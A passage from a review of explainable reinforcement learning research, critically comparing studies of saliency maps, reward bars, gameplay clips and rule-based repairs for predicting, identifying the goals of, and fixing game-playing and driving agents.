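They also tried a small version of Pac-Man, on a 13-by-13 grid, and saw little sign of the kind of plan they had found in Sokoban. After some experimenting, they found that probes could predict which squares the agent would leave in its next 16 moves. The probes could predict the direction well only with information from neighbouring squares. The researchers call these results very preliminary. They report no edits in this game, so it is unclear whether the agent uses the information.

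For agents that play Atari games, the evidence is thinner. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined a Pong agent with only three active neurons in one layer. One neuron's activity carried almost no information about whether the agent would move up, move down or stay, but it was related to the value of the state. Switching that neuron off reduced the agent's score from 19.4 to 7.4, although the correlations alone would have suggested that it hardly mattered for choosing moves. The drop in score doesn't show what the neuron does. If it normally adds a steady amount to the preference for one move, removing it could make the agent play worse even if it carries no information about the game.

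*Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives individual neurons labels made of simple conditions. For example, one neuron in a Blackjack agent is active mostly when the player's cards total 17 to 21. To test the labels in Lunar Lander, the researchers changed the features used in them, such as the lander's position, and the agent's actions changed as predicted. However, changing the position also affects other neurons, so this test can't show that the labelled neuron caused the change in action. Editing the neuron itself would be a better test.

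Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, used probes on networks that predict the next screen in Breakout and Pong rather than choose actions. In one of these networks, a probe accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the ball's horizontal position in Breakout and 97 per cent in Pong. When Zhang shifted the activations in the direction the probe had found, larger shifts changed the predictions more.

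Zhang takes this as confirmation that the network uses the information. But pushing harder in almost any direction would probably change the predictions more, and the paper reports no comparison with random directions for this test. The paper also measures only how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved the right way. Even if it did, the result would apply only to how this network predicts the game, because another network chooses the joystick commands.

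## Which explanations help people predict an agent or identify its goal?

An explanation can be true of an agent without helping people understand it. Four studies compared several kinds of explanation by scoring what people could work out from them. One used a purpose-built strategy game, and the other three used Ms. Pac-Man agents.

### Saliency maps and reward bars in a strategy game

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, compared saliency maps with reward bars, which show a separate Q-value for each kind of reward. They built a small game with a map divided into four quarters. At each decision, the agent must attack the object in one of the quarters. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses points when it or its allies take damage.

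The 124 participants came from Oregon State University. The researchers excluded computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. One group saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars, one saw both and one saw neither. Everyone saw the game map and the score. Participants predicted each of the agent's 14 attacks. After each prediction, they saw the actual attack and any explanation their group received, so an explanation could only help them predict later attacks. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers graded the descriptions.

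People who saw both reward bars and saliency maps wrote significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). When the researchers pooled the groups, the advantage of seeing reward bars was significant (p = 0.012), but the advantage of seeing saliency maps was not (p = 0.086).

However, the marking may have favoured people who saw the bars. One of the four basic ideas that earned marks was that the agent tries to maximise its score, and the researchers' tutorial had described the bars as the agent's prediction of its future score. Of the 46 people who mentioned maximising the score, 36 had seen the bars, and some of them may have been repeating the tutorial.

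A fault in the agent provides better evidence for reward bars. Even its Q-values for attacking enemies included large penalties for harming allies. It had learned these values during training, when it sometimes attacked at random, and they no longer made sense once the random attacks stopped. Only eight people noticed this, and all eight had seen reward bars. The evidence for saliency maps is weaker. Of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when close to death, 10 had seen the maps, but about half of all participants had, so this could easily be chance.

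The explanations did not clearly improve predictions. No group got better over the 14 decisions, and which group did best depended on the decision:

- At four decisions, at least 75 per cent of the people without explanations were right, so there was little left to explain.
- At two decisions, the agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of its kind, and every group did worse than guessing. At one of these, everyone who saw only reward bars was wrong.
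- At three decisions, people with both explanations did worst and people with neither did best.

Anderson and colleagues attribute the last result to too much information. At one of those three decisions, the agent attacked the enemy with the least health. People without explanations could find that rule, while people with both explanations tried to consider everything they had seen. The group with both also ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. The researchers picked out these decisions after seeing the results, so the pattern needs another test. Even so, the group that described the agent best was no better at predicting it, which is a reason not to treat a good description as proof that someone can predict an agent.

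### Better clips or added saliency maps?

*Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the choice of gameplay moments shown to people matters more than the addition of saliency maps. The study used three DQN agents trained on Ms. Pac-Man with different rewards. One was rewarded with the normal score, one only for eating energy pills, and one with the normal score and a large extra penalty whenever a ghost caught it.

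Each of the 133 participants saw five short clips of each agent. About half saw clips picked at random from the agent's play, and the others saw important and varied moments picked by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. About half of each group also saw a saliency map on top of the video.

The researchers had to change how HIGHLIGHTS-DIV measures importance. The original measure depends on the lowest Q-value, which could be arbitrary here because several joystick commands have the same effect and the agents ignored some of them. The new measure is the gap between the two highest Q-values. But if the two best commands move Ms. Pac-Man the same way, the gap can be close to zero no matter how dangerous the moment is.

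In one task, people chose up to three objects they thought mattered most to each agent, gaining points for right objects and losing points for wrong ones. In the other, they saw two agents at a time and chose the one they would want to play on their behalf, so guessing would be right half the time.

| What people saw | Score for important objects | Better agent chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 1.50 | 54% |
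| Random clips with saliency maps | 0.73 | 65% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips | 2.50 | 70% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips with saliency maps | 2.55 | 71% |

HIGHLIGHTS-DIV significantly improved people's choice of objects, with or without saliency maps, but it significantly improved the choice of agent only for people who saw no maps. This extends the earlier HIGHLIGHTS results from simpler agents to deep networks.

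Saliency maps did not significantly improve either score. Among people shown random clips, those who also saw the maps scored half as high for important objects as those who did not. Huber and colleagues tested only whether the maps helped, and got a p-value of 0.965. The same test in the opposite direction would have given about 0.035, which is some evidence that the maps misled people here.

The maps may have helped people describe the agents' strategies. Among people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, those with maps wrote somewhat better descriptions (2.13 points against 1.50, p = 0.088) and noticed more often that the agents relied mainly on the area around Ms. Pac-Man. But fewer than a third of the reasons people gave for their answers mentioned the maps. *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (2022), a shorter account of the study, quotes a participant who did not know whether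 it was better for an agent to look around the whole board or concentrate on a small area, which a map of what affects the agent's output cannot show.

The shorter account also points out that every test of a local explanation requires choosing which moments to explain. Anderson and colleagues, for instance, chose theirs by hand. If this choice matters as much as it did here, a method may look good or bad partly because of the moments researchers tested it on.

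### Reward bars in place of saliency maps

Septon, Huber and colleagues used almost the same design in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, but replaced the saliency maps with reward bars. After screening, 127 people judged four agents that drove on a simulated motorway, and 159 judged three Ms. Pac-Man agents. They saw moments of each agent's behaviour, chosen either by HIGHLIGHTS or at random. People without reward bars watched a short video of each moment, while those with them saw a still picture next to the bars.

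Participants were given two kinds of reward at a time, such as driving fast and changing lanes, and said which one the agent prioritised, or that it had no preference. With three possible answers, random guessing would be right a third of the time.

Reward bars significantly improved accuracy in both games, regardless of how the program picked the moments to show. Choosing them with HIGHLIGHTS significantly improved accuracy only in Ms. Pac-Man, and only for people without reward bars.

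The explanations may have helped when two rewards were close in value. One driving agent earned 8 points for speed and 5 for changing lanes, and one Ms. Pac-Man agent valued edible ghosts only slightly more than dots. The table shows how often people judged these cases correctly.

| What people saw | Fast driver | Ghost hunter |
|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 18% | 12% |
| HIGHLIGHTS moments | 26% | 30% |
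| Random moments with reward bars | 44% | 20% |
| HIGHLIGHTS moments with reward bars | 55% | 31% |

No group did better than guessing for the ghost-hunting agent. HIGHLIGHTS still made people less wrong, perhaps because random clips mostly show Ms. Pac-Man eating dots.

The Ms. Pac-Man test was also unusually favourable to reward bars. The training rewards alone did not determine the right answers, because dots are so common that an agent can end up chasing them even if each one is worth little. Septon and colleagues instead chose the right answers by inspecting each agent's Q-values and its behaviour over several full games. The bars display the same Q-values, so participants could partly read the answers off the chart. In the motorway test, the right answers followed from the training rewards, so the benefit of the bars there is more convincing. The researchers themselves suggest that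 reward bars may have suited the task too well.

### One screen, four possible goals

In their goal-identification study, published in October 2025, Towers and colleagues made the task harder. They showed people one screen and one explanation at a time and asked which of four goals the agent had learned. Each goal corresponded to a different reward function in Ms. Pac-Man:

- *Eat dots* gave 1 point per dot, which is a reward every two or three steps.
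- *Eat energy pills and ghosts* gave 1 point for each, or roughly one reward every 20 to 30 steps.
- *Survive* gave half a point for every step the agent stayed alive.
- *Lose a life* took away half a point for every step the agent stayed alive.

The researchers trained one DQN agent on each goal for 10 million steps, then compared four kinds of explanation. The dataset similarity explanation was a clip of the agent's play from a similar situation. The reward forecast was a chart of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps, with a one-sentence summary by the language model GPT-4o. The third explanation was a sentence naming the agent's next action, and the fourth was a SARFA saliency map for that action.

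The participants were 100 people recruited online from North America and the UK. Each answered four questions about each explanation method, which gave 400 answers per method. The questions used 20 screens, each with an explanation from each of the four agents. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would give 25%.

| Explanation | Eat dots | Pills and ghosts | Survive | Lose a life | Overall |
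|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar clips | 41 | 69 | 58 | 45 | 53.0 |
| Reward forecast | 31 | 31 | 27 | 51 | 34.9 |
| Next action | 25 | 18 | 46 | 26 | 28.7 |
| SARFA | 27 | 21 | 27 | 16 | 22.5 |

People did significantly better than guessing for every goal only when they used the clips. With the clips, 44 of the 100 people identified at least three of the four agents they saw, compared with between 5 and 9 people for the other methods. Guessing would lead to about 5.

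The clips were least helpful when two goals produced similar play. Participants who saw the dot-eating agent chose "pills and ghosts" slightly more often (46 per cent) than the right answer. Participants also often mistook the agent that tried to lose a life for one that hunted ghosts, which makes sense because both move towards ghosts.

The reward forecasts helped people identify only one of the four goals. "Lose a life" was the only goal with negative rewards, so people could recognise it by the minus sign. They chose "lose a life" for 51 per cent of the forecasts for that goal and for only 8 per cent of the others. The other three goals should also have been recognisable from how often the rewards came, but people's accuracy on them was between 27 and 31 per cent, below the 33 per cent expected from ruling out "lose a life" and guessing.

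Someone who looked only at the sign and otherwise guessed would have been right half the time overall. Participants were right 34.9 per cent of the time, so many of them missed even the sign. The forecasts contained enough information to do much better, but participants could not extract it.

Naming the next action seemed to help people identify the survival agent, mostly because they favoured the answer "survive". They chose it 46 per cent of the time when it was right and 41 per cent of the time when the agent was trying to eat dots. Towers also found that on 9 of the 20 screens, agents with different goals shared the same best action, so people could not distinguish those agents by that action alone.

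With SARFA, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people consistently misread the maps, but the evidence is weak, because the same thing would happen about a third of the time if everyone guessed at random. The strongest example is the agent that tried to lose a life, which 37 per cent of people took for a dot-eater. A likely reason for the poor overall result is that the map doesn't distinguish approach from avoidance. A ghost matters both to an agent that runs from it and to one that runs into it, so it could be bright on both maps.

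SARFA is meant to mark what matters for one move, while identifying a goal requires people to infer a long-term aim from that move. SARFA may therefore still be useful despite these results, but people who want to know an agent's goal shouldn't expect a saliency map to help.

### How confidence compared with accuracy

After each answer, participants rated their confidence on a five-point scale from "very unconfident" to "very confident". After finishing with each kind of explanation, they rated how well it had helped them understand the agent's goal. In the table, a confident answer is one given either of the top two confidence ratings.

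| Explanation | Share of answers that were confident | Confident answers that were right | Understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar clips | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Next action | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| SARFA | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |
| Reward forecast | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |

People were confident in almost half of their answers with SARFA, and those answers were no better than guesses. For the next-action sentence, the 48 "very confident" answers were right only 21 per cent of the time. Confidence meant more with the clips, where accuracy rose from 31 per cent for "unconfident" answers to 60 per cent for "very confident" ones. (Five "very unconfident" answers do not fit this pattern, since four of them were right.)

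Confident people were not much more accurate than hesitant ones. The correlation between a person's average confidence and overall accuracy was 0.159, so confidence accounted for less than 3 per cent of the variation in accuracy. People who said they knew Ms. Pac-Man well were also no more accurate than people with minimal knowledge of it. They were right 34.6 per cent of the time, compared with 35.6 per cent.

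People's ratings of the methods partly matched the methods' accuracy. They rated the clips highest, and the clips were also the most accurate. But they rated the forecasts lowest, although these came second for accuracy, and they rated the next-action sentence almost as highly as the clips, although it was barely more than half as accurate. Among people who saw the forecasts, the 13 who said they had understood nothing were right 42 per cent of the time, while the 34 who said they had mostly understood were right 31 per cent of the time. Those groups are too small to show that understanding reduced accuracy, but anyone relying on the ratings would have expected the second group to do better.

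### How far can the result be trusted?

Towers and colleagues name several weaknesses of their study, including that each person answered only four questions per method. One careless mistake therefore changes a person's score a lot. The 400 answers per method are still enough to rule out chance as the reason for the overall gap between 53 and 35 per cent. But the percentage for each goal comes from only about 100 answers and could be off by 10 points in either direction, so most of the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

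The study also had no attention checks after the opening questions, and some people may have clicked through it. Most spent between three and six minutes on the 16 questions, or about 11 to 22 seconds on each. Almost all of those who took more than eight minutes scored above 35 per cent. Careless answers pull the scores for every method towards 25 per cent, so the true differences between methods may be larger than the study found. Carelessness may also have lowered scores more for the forecasts than for the clips, since a chart takes effort to read. Several participants wrote that they could not follow the charts, so the forecasts might work better for developers or people with some training.

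Another problem is that the agents sometimes pursued their own goals badly. One participant could not tell whether an agent meant to be eaten or "was just a little bit rubbish". Nobody measured how often people would identify these agents after watching several full games, so it is unclear how close 53 per cent is to the best possible score.

The researchers developed the two most accurate methods and also designed the task. Its question about long-term goals suits explanations that look ahead, while a task about which object triggered a particular turn might have favoured SARFA. There is no sign that the researchers rigged the comparison, and they published the anonymised answers and reported how little the forecasts helped.

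The most important gap is that no group just watched the agent play. Every question came with a still screen and an explanation, and only the clips showed the agent moving. People may have recognised the ghost hunter because they saw it hunt ghosts, in which case any clip of the same length would have worked as well. The study therefore shows that a few seconds of play reveal more about an agent's goal than a saliency map, a chart or the name of one move, but not that choosing a clip of a similar situation helps.

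The missing comparison could easily be made by giving one group randomly chosen clips of the same agent's play. Huber and colleagues included such a group and found that well-chosen clips worked better than random ones. Septon and colleagues also included one, and found that still pictures with reward bars worked better than random videos, so watching an agent play is not always the best way to find out what it values. The reward bars had labels such as "eating normal pills", which come close to stating the goal. The forecasts of Towers and colleagues showed when rewards would come, but not what they were for.

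### Testing people or asking for their opinions

Most research on explaining agents does not test the explanations on people. Towers and colleagues cite a survey by Milani and colleagues, which found that only 16 of 74 papers included a user study. Even fewer may have measured usefulness, because a user study can consist entirely of opinion ratings. Towers's thesis criticises this reliance on opinion ratings, including in one of its own earlier surveys.

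Gyevnar and Towers argue that researchers should measure what people can do with an explanation rather than how highly they rate it. Explanations have different purposes and audiences, so one that helps a developer find a fault may not help a customer decide whether to trust a product. Ratings of clarity or satisfaction do not test whether an explanation achieved its purpose. They may also depend heavily on who the participants are and how the questions are worded, which makes the results hard to reproduce. Researchers often borrow a standard satisfaction questionnaire without the survey-design expertise it requires, and present high ratings as proof that the explanation works.

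The goal-identification results support this argument, because people were often confident and wrong. Septon and colleagues' results also support it, because reward bars made people more accurate than HIGHLIGHTS videos did, but no more confident or satisfied.

Objective tests have their own blind spots, however. Each one excludes explanations that contain the answer:

- A test of whether people can predict the next action cannot fairly include an explanation that names it.
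- A test of goal identification cannot include an explanation that states the goal. It also requires several reward functions and a trained agent for each.
- A test of which change to the state would alter the agent's action cannot easily include counterfactual explanations, since they show such a change.
- A test of what the agent is trying to do over its next few moves avoids these problems and suits long games, but there is no agreed way to establish the right answer.

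The choice of test therefore affects which explanation methods can be fairly compared. In the goal-identification study, clearly labelled reward bars would probably have scored best, because each agent had only one kind of reward and the label would have named it. The bars would have been a useful explanation, but the test would only have measured whether participants could read the labels.

Gyevnar and Towers also recommend including a group that gets no explanation, to show how well people do by guessing or from general knowledge. They suggest that a description of the next action could sometimes serve as this baseline, and Towers used the next-action sentence that way. That sentence is a reasonable baseline for SARFA, which also concerns a single action, but a poor one for a video.

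Two comparisons from 2026 also scored people's predictions. *CausalXRL* tested causal graphs, and *Translate Policy to Language* tested written explanations. Neither shows how such explanations compare with clips or reward bars, because the agents and tasks were different.

Ratings are still worth collecting alongside such tests. Researchers could not have discovered that people were overconfident without asking them how confident they were. A developer who wrongly feels sure of an agent's goal may stop testing for faults. Ratings can also show whether people would be willing to use an explanation, and people may not use a method they find unpleasant, however accurate it makes them.

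Participants' comments can show why a method failed. Several people in the goal-identification study complained that, according to the next-action sentence, Ms. Pac-Man would move into a wall. The sentence was correct, because an agent can choose a command that has no effect, but nobody had told them this. Others said that the saliency maps and videos were too small to see clearly. Better instructions and larger pictures could fix these problems without changing the methods.

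## Do explanations help anyone find and repair a faulty agent?

Repair is a stricter test of an explanation than prediction, because the programmer has to change something and the repaired agent's score shows whether the change worked. Someone who wrongly believes that a Ms. Pac-Man agent runs from ghosts, when it is only chasing dots, can still predict most of its turns. But a programmer with the same belief will struggle to work out why the agent keeps dying, because it never learned to avoid ghosts.

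The score means little without a comparison, because an agent may improve only because it trained for longer, and a good programmer may find the fault without any explanation. An explanation helped only if the same person or program, with the same time and tools, does worse without it.

Many studies test whether explanations help people find a faulty agent, but not whether they help people repair it. In such studies, people have used saliency maps to spot agents that relied on planted hint pixels, and altered frames to spot an agent that could not see its own ship.

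### Finding the fault

Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, trained three agents to play Frogger, none of which used a deep network, and gave two of them deliberate weaknesses. One weak agent could see cars from so far away that it became too cautious and often ran out of time. The second lost 10,000 points for falling into the river, instead of the 200 the others lost, and never learned to cross. On average, the good agent reached level 4.6, the cautious one level 2.0 and the one with the larger river penalty level 1.0.

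The researchers made 11 kinds of video summary, showing, for example, situations the agent met often or rarely, or moments when it was least certain what to do. Each participant saw six kinds and marked the parts of the board where each player needed more practice. The researchers compared answers from 77 people with where each agent had died, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1.

No kind of summary worked for every agent. Clips of rare situations scored 0.00 for the good agent but 0.75 for the cautious one (lower is better). A mixture of common and rare situations did best overall, with 0.01 for the good agent, 0.04 for the cautious one and 0.44 for the one that avoided water.

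That last score is hard to interpret. The agent that feared water never jumped into the river, so it never died there. A participant who correctly answered that it needed practice on the river would therefore have been marked wrong. The study also compared only versions of its own method and had no group that watched ordinary play.

In Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025), in *ASQ-IT*, people choose which clips to see. On a simulated motorway, a user picks a start, an end and a condition from menus, and the program turns these into a logical formula. For example,

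behind ∧ F(¬behind) ∧ FG(lane 4)

describes a clip in which the agent starts behind another car, at some point is no longer behind one, and finishes in lane 4. (F means "at some point", G means "from then on", and ¬ means "not".) The program reads through recorded play until it reaches the end of a matching stretch, then reads backwards to find the start.

To test ASQ-IT, the researchers combined two policies into one faulty agent. The agent drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen, and from then on it tried to crash. Thirteen graduate students watched two clips of the fault and guessed what triggered it. They then checked their guesses, either with ASQ-IT or with 40 clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, and gave a final answer. Naming the exact trigger scored 3 points.

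| System | People | Average score, first guess | Average score, final answer | Exact trigger in final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQ-IT | 8 | 1.00 | 1.88 | 4 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | 5 | 2.00 | 1.40 | 1 |

People using ASQ-IT could search for counterexamples, such as clips of the agent above a car in a different lane. All five people using HIGHLIGHTS-DIV had to wait for one to appear, and they complained of a lack of control.

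The scores are weaker evidence than these comments. The HIGHLIGHTS-DIV group started with higher scores, so it had less room to improve. At first, participants could list several guesses and earn 2 points if the right trigger was among them. The final answer had to be a single guess, which could not score 2, so the three of the five people in the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV group who started on 2 had to go up or down. The trigger also consisted of two items from ASQ-IT's menus. A fault that depended on speed, which the menus did not cover, would have been a harder test.

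### Restarting training at the decisive moments

Other researchers pass the explanation to a training program, which can attempt the repair without a person. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, look for the steps that decide an episode. They train a second network, the mask, to replace some of the agent's actions with random ones while minimising

|η(masked agent) − η(original agent)|,

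where η is the expected total reward. The mask must randomise at least a set share of the steps, so it learns to interfere where the action hardly matters. In Pong, that is while the ball travels towards the opponent. The steps it leaves alone are the critical ones.

To repair an agent, the program replays an episode up to the critical steps and continues training from there. StateMask gave larger gains than three other ways of finding critical steps in all four games in the main table, but the gains were small. The agent's winning rate rose by 2.40 percentage points in Connect 4, compared with 1.33 to 2.00 for the other methods, and by 0.47 points in the card game DouDizhu, compared with 0 to 0.20. The table doesn't include an agent that restarted from randomly chosen steps, so it doesn't show how much of each gain came from extra training.

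*RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) added that comparison. It also changed the repair, because an agent that always restarts from critical states can become too specialised in them. RICE starts some episodes from critical states and the rest from the normal beginning, and rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. The table shows five of the eight tasks. Higher (or less negative) numbers are better.

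| Task | Before repair | Ordinary further training | Critical states only | RICE, random states | RICE, critical states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, a simulated robot | 3,559 | 3,639 | 3,652 | 3,649 | 3,664 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.36 | 14.93 | 14.53 | 15.09 | 16.56 |
| Network defence | −23.64 | −23.58 | −26.98 | −25.94 | −20.02 |
| Driving | 10.30 | 13.37 | 7.62 | 11.72 | 17.03 |
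| Evading a malware detector | 42.20 | 49.33 | 50.13 | 48.60 | 57.53 |

In driving, restarting from random states raised the reward by 1.42 and restarting from critical states raised it by 6.73, so most of the improvement came from the choice of states. In Hopper, restarting from random states produced about 86 per cent of the improvement, and the remainder was smaller than the variation between runs. Without the comparison with random restarts, the explanation would have appeared to help in both tasks.

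The "critical states only" column shows that useful information can still lead to a bad repair. The method in that column uses the same explanation as the method in the last column, but it made the driving and network-defence agents worse.

RICE finds critical states with a simplified version of StateMask. The original version gave almost the same results, so the comparison is between one kind of explanation and random choice. That explanation identifies when an episode was decided, but not what the agent did wrong. The researchers also point out that an agent may already take the best action in a critical state, in which case practising there achieves little.

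### Correcting an agent with its own rules

*Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) presents LEGIBLE, a method that repairs an agent without retraining it. LEGIBLE records a DQN agent's choices and searches for rules that describe them, such as "don't go north if there is a wall to the north and no food that way". It then derives more rules from symmetries that people have supplied. In Pac-Man, rotating the board in 90-degree steps turns the rule about north into rules about east, south and west.

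Next, the agent plays while the program enforces the new rules. If the reward rises significantly, the agent had probably learned the right behaviour in one direction but not in the others. The program then combines the rules that helped. The agents received lists of features, such as the direction of the nearest food, instead of screen images.

| Task | Original agent | Twice the training | Original agent with rules |
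|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, small board | 1,024 | 1,018 | 1,269 |
| Pac-Man, full-sized board | 1,591 | 1,552 | 2,014 |
| Motorway, fast version | 48.1 | 74.3 | 193.8 |
| Roundabout | 361 | 499 | 777 |
| Road junction | 11.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 |

The rules did better than doubling the training in all 11 tasks, but some of the information in them came from people. Anyone who knows Pac-Man could write a rule against walking into walls without studying the agent, and nobody tested how well such handwritten rules would work.

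The program also tries between about 20 and 120 sets of rules for each agent and keeps the ones that help. Such a search might find improvements even among meaningless rules, so Tappler and colleagues also tested random ones. On the full-sized Pac-Man board, 16 per cent of LEGIBLE's rule sets significantly improved the agent, while none of the random sets did. This is good evidence that LEGIBLE's rules contained real information.

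The driving results are less convincing. On the ordinary motorway, 14 per cent of the random rule sets helped, compared with 5 per cent of LEGIBLE's, and chance alone could produce about 5 per cent at the significance level the researchers used. Random rules also helped more often in two other driving tasks. The researchers did not report how much an agent would gain from combining the best random rules, or compare LEGIBLE with any other kind of explanation.

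### Did the repair work?

After a repair, someone must decide whether to keep the new policy. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied this decision with 280 people and an agent that collected coloured balls in a grid while avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, participants corrected the agent's moves, and a program picked the ready-made policy that best matched their corrections. The new policy was sometimes worse than the old one.

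One group was told only that the agent had changed, and the program adopted every change automatically. The other three groups saw the old and new policies side by side and chose between them. One of these groups watched the policies on the board they had just corrected, another on a random board, and the third on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. The researchers judged the choices by each policy's average score over 18 boards.

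When the change had made the agent worse, people who saw the board with the largest difference chose correctly 72.7 per cent of the time, compared with 42.0 per cent for those who saw the board they had corrected. Their final agents scored 9.77 on average, compared with 8.11 in the group without demonstrations. Seeing the board they had corrected was better only for judging whether the agent had improved on that board.

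The two groups gave their demonstrations almost equal satisfaction ratings (4.90 for the largest difference and 4.98 for the familiar board), even though their accuracy differed. People who saw the familiar board felt more strongly that they could see how their corrections had changed the agent.

The study compared four ways of presenting a change, and the large gap for harmful changes is convincing. But the program has to score both policies to find the board with the largest difference, so it could also calculate which policy is better on average without asking anyone. People's judgement is most needed when no such score is available, and the study did not test a way of choosing boards for that case.

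### A contest between methods

These studies used different agents, faults and measures, so their results can't show which explanations are best for repair. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a direct comparison, EvalXRL. It describes a pilot as the next step, but no pilot results appear to have been published by early December.

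In each trial, a language model that can write and run code receives a faulty agent and one explanation method. The model can use the method repeatedly, form a hypothesis, test it, change the code and retrain the agent. A separate program that the model cannot alter then measures the agent's performance. The researchers plan at least six trials for every combination of fault and method.

The planned tasks are collecting treasure in a grid, cooling a data centre and controlling traffic lights. One fault is a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high. Another is a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99 in the treasure game, where a large treasure is worth 10 points and a small one 1. If the large treasure is two steps further away, it counts as only 10 × 0.3² = 0.9, so the agent takes the small one.

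The repair score is

(P_repaired − P_broken) / (P_healthy − P_broken),

where P is the agent's performance. Suppose that the broken agent earns 20 points, a healthy one earns 100 and the repaired one earns 60. The score is then 40/80 = 0.5. The main score cannot fall below 0 or rise above 1, but the researchers will also report the unrestricted figure, because they expect some explanations to make repairs worse by drawing attention to a symptom that isn't the cause.

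Two control conditions make the score meaningful. In one, the language model gets no explanation method. If it scores 0.4 without a method and 0.5 with one, the method added only 0.1. In the other, the researchers tell the model what the fault is. If it still scores only 0.6, most of the remaining difficulty is in making the repair, and no explanation of the fault is likely to help much more.

The control without an explanation method is especially important here because the language model can read the source code. It might notice a discount factor of 0.3 without studying the agent's behaviour, or recognise a common bug from its training data. Rachum and colleagues also cite ALMANACS, a benchmark from outside reinforcement learning in which a language model predicted another model's behaviour. No explanation method led to better predictions than having no explanation.

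### Would an explanation that helps a language model help a person?

Rachum and colleagues argue that a method that fails to help a language model is unlikely to help a person, but that one that succeeds may still not help a person. The second claim is clearly right, since a language model might make good use of a decision tree with hundreds of end points, which a person could not keep in mind.

A language model may be a poor substitute for people when testing explanations that are meant to be watched. In the goal-identification study, short clips of play helped people far more than charts or saliency maps did. A language model might get little from the same clips, especially if it received them as a list of positions, and a method that works well for people would then score too low on the benchmark. The researchers acknowledge that the result would also depend on the instructions and example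 code supplied with each method.

There is some evidence that tests with people and tests with language models can agree. In *Translate Policy to Language*, the same written explanations helped both people and language models predict an agent's decisions. But the study tested prediction rather than finding or repairing faults, and its explanations were text, which suits a language model.

The researchers suggest checking the benchmark against interviews with about 12 people who have programming experience. Participants would answer questions about the agent instead of repairing it, because repairs would depend on programming skill as well as the explanation. Even close agreement between the benchmark and the interviews would therefore not show whether the explanations help people make repairs. The benchmark could still be useful without that evidence, since language models now do some of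 this debugging.
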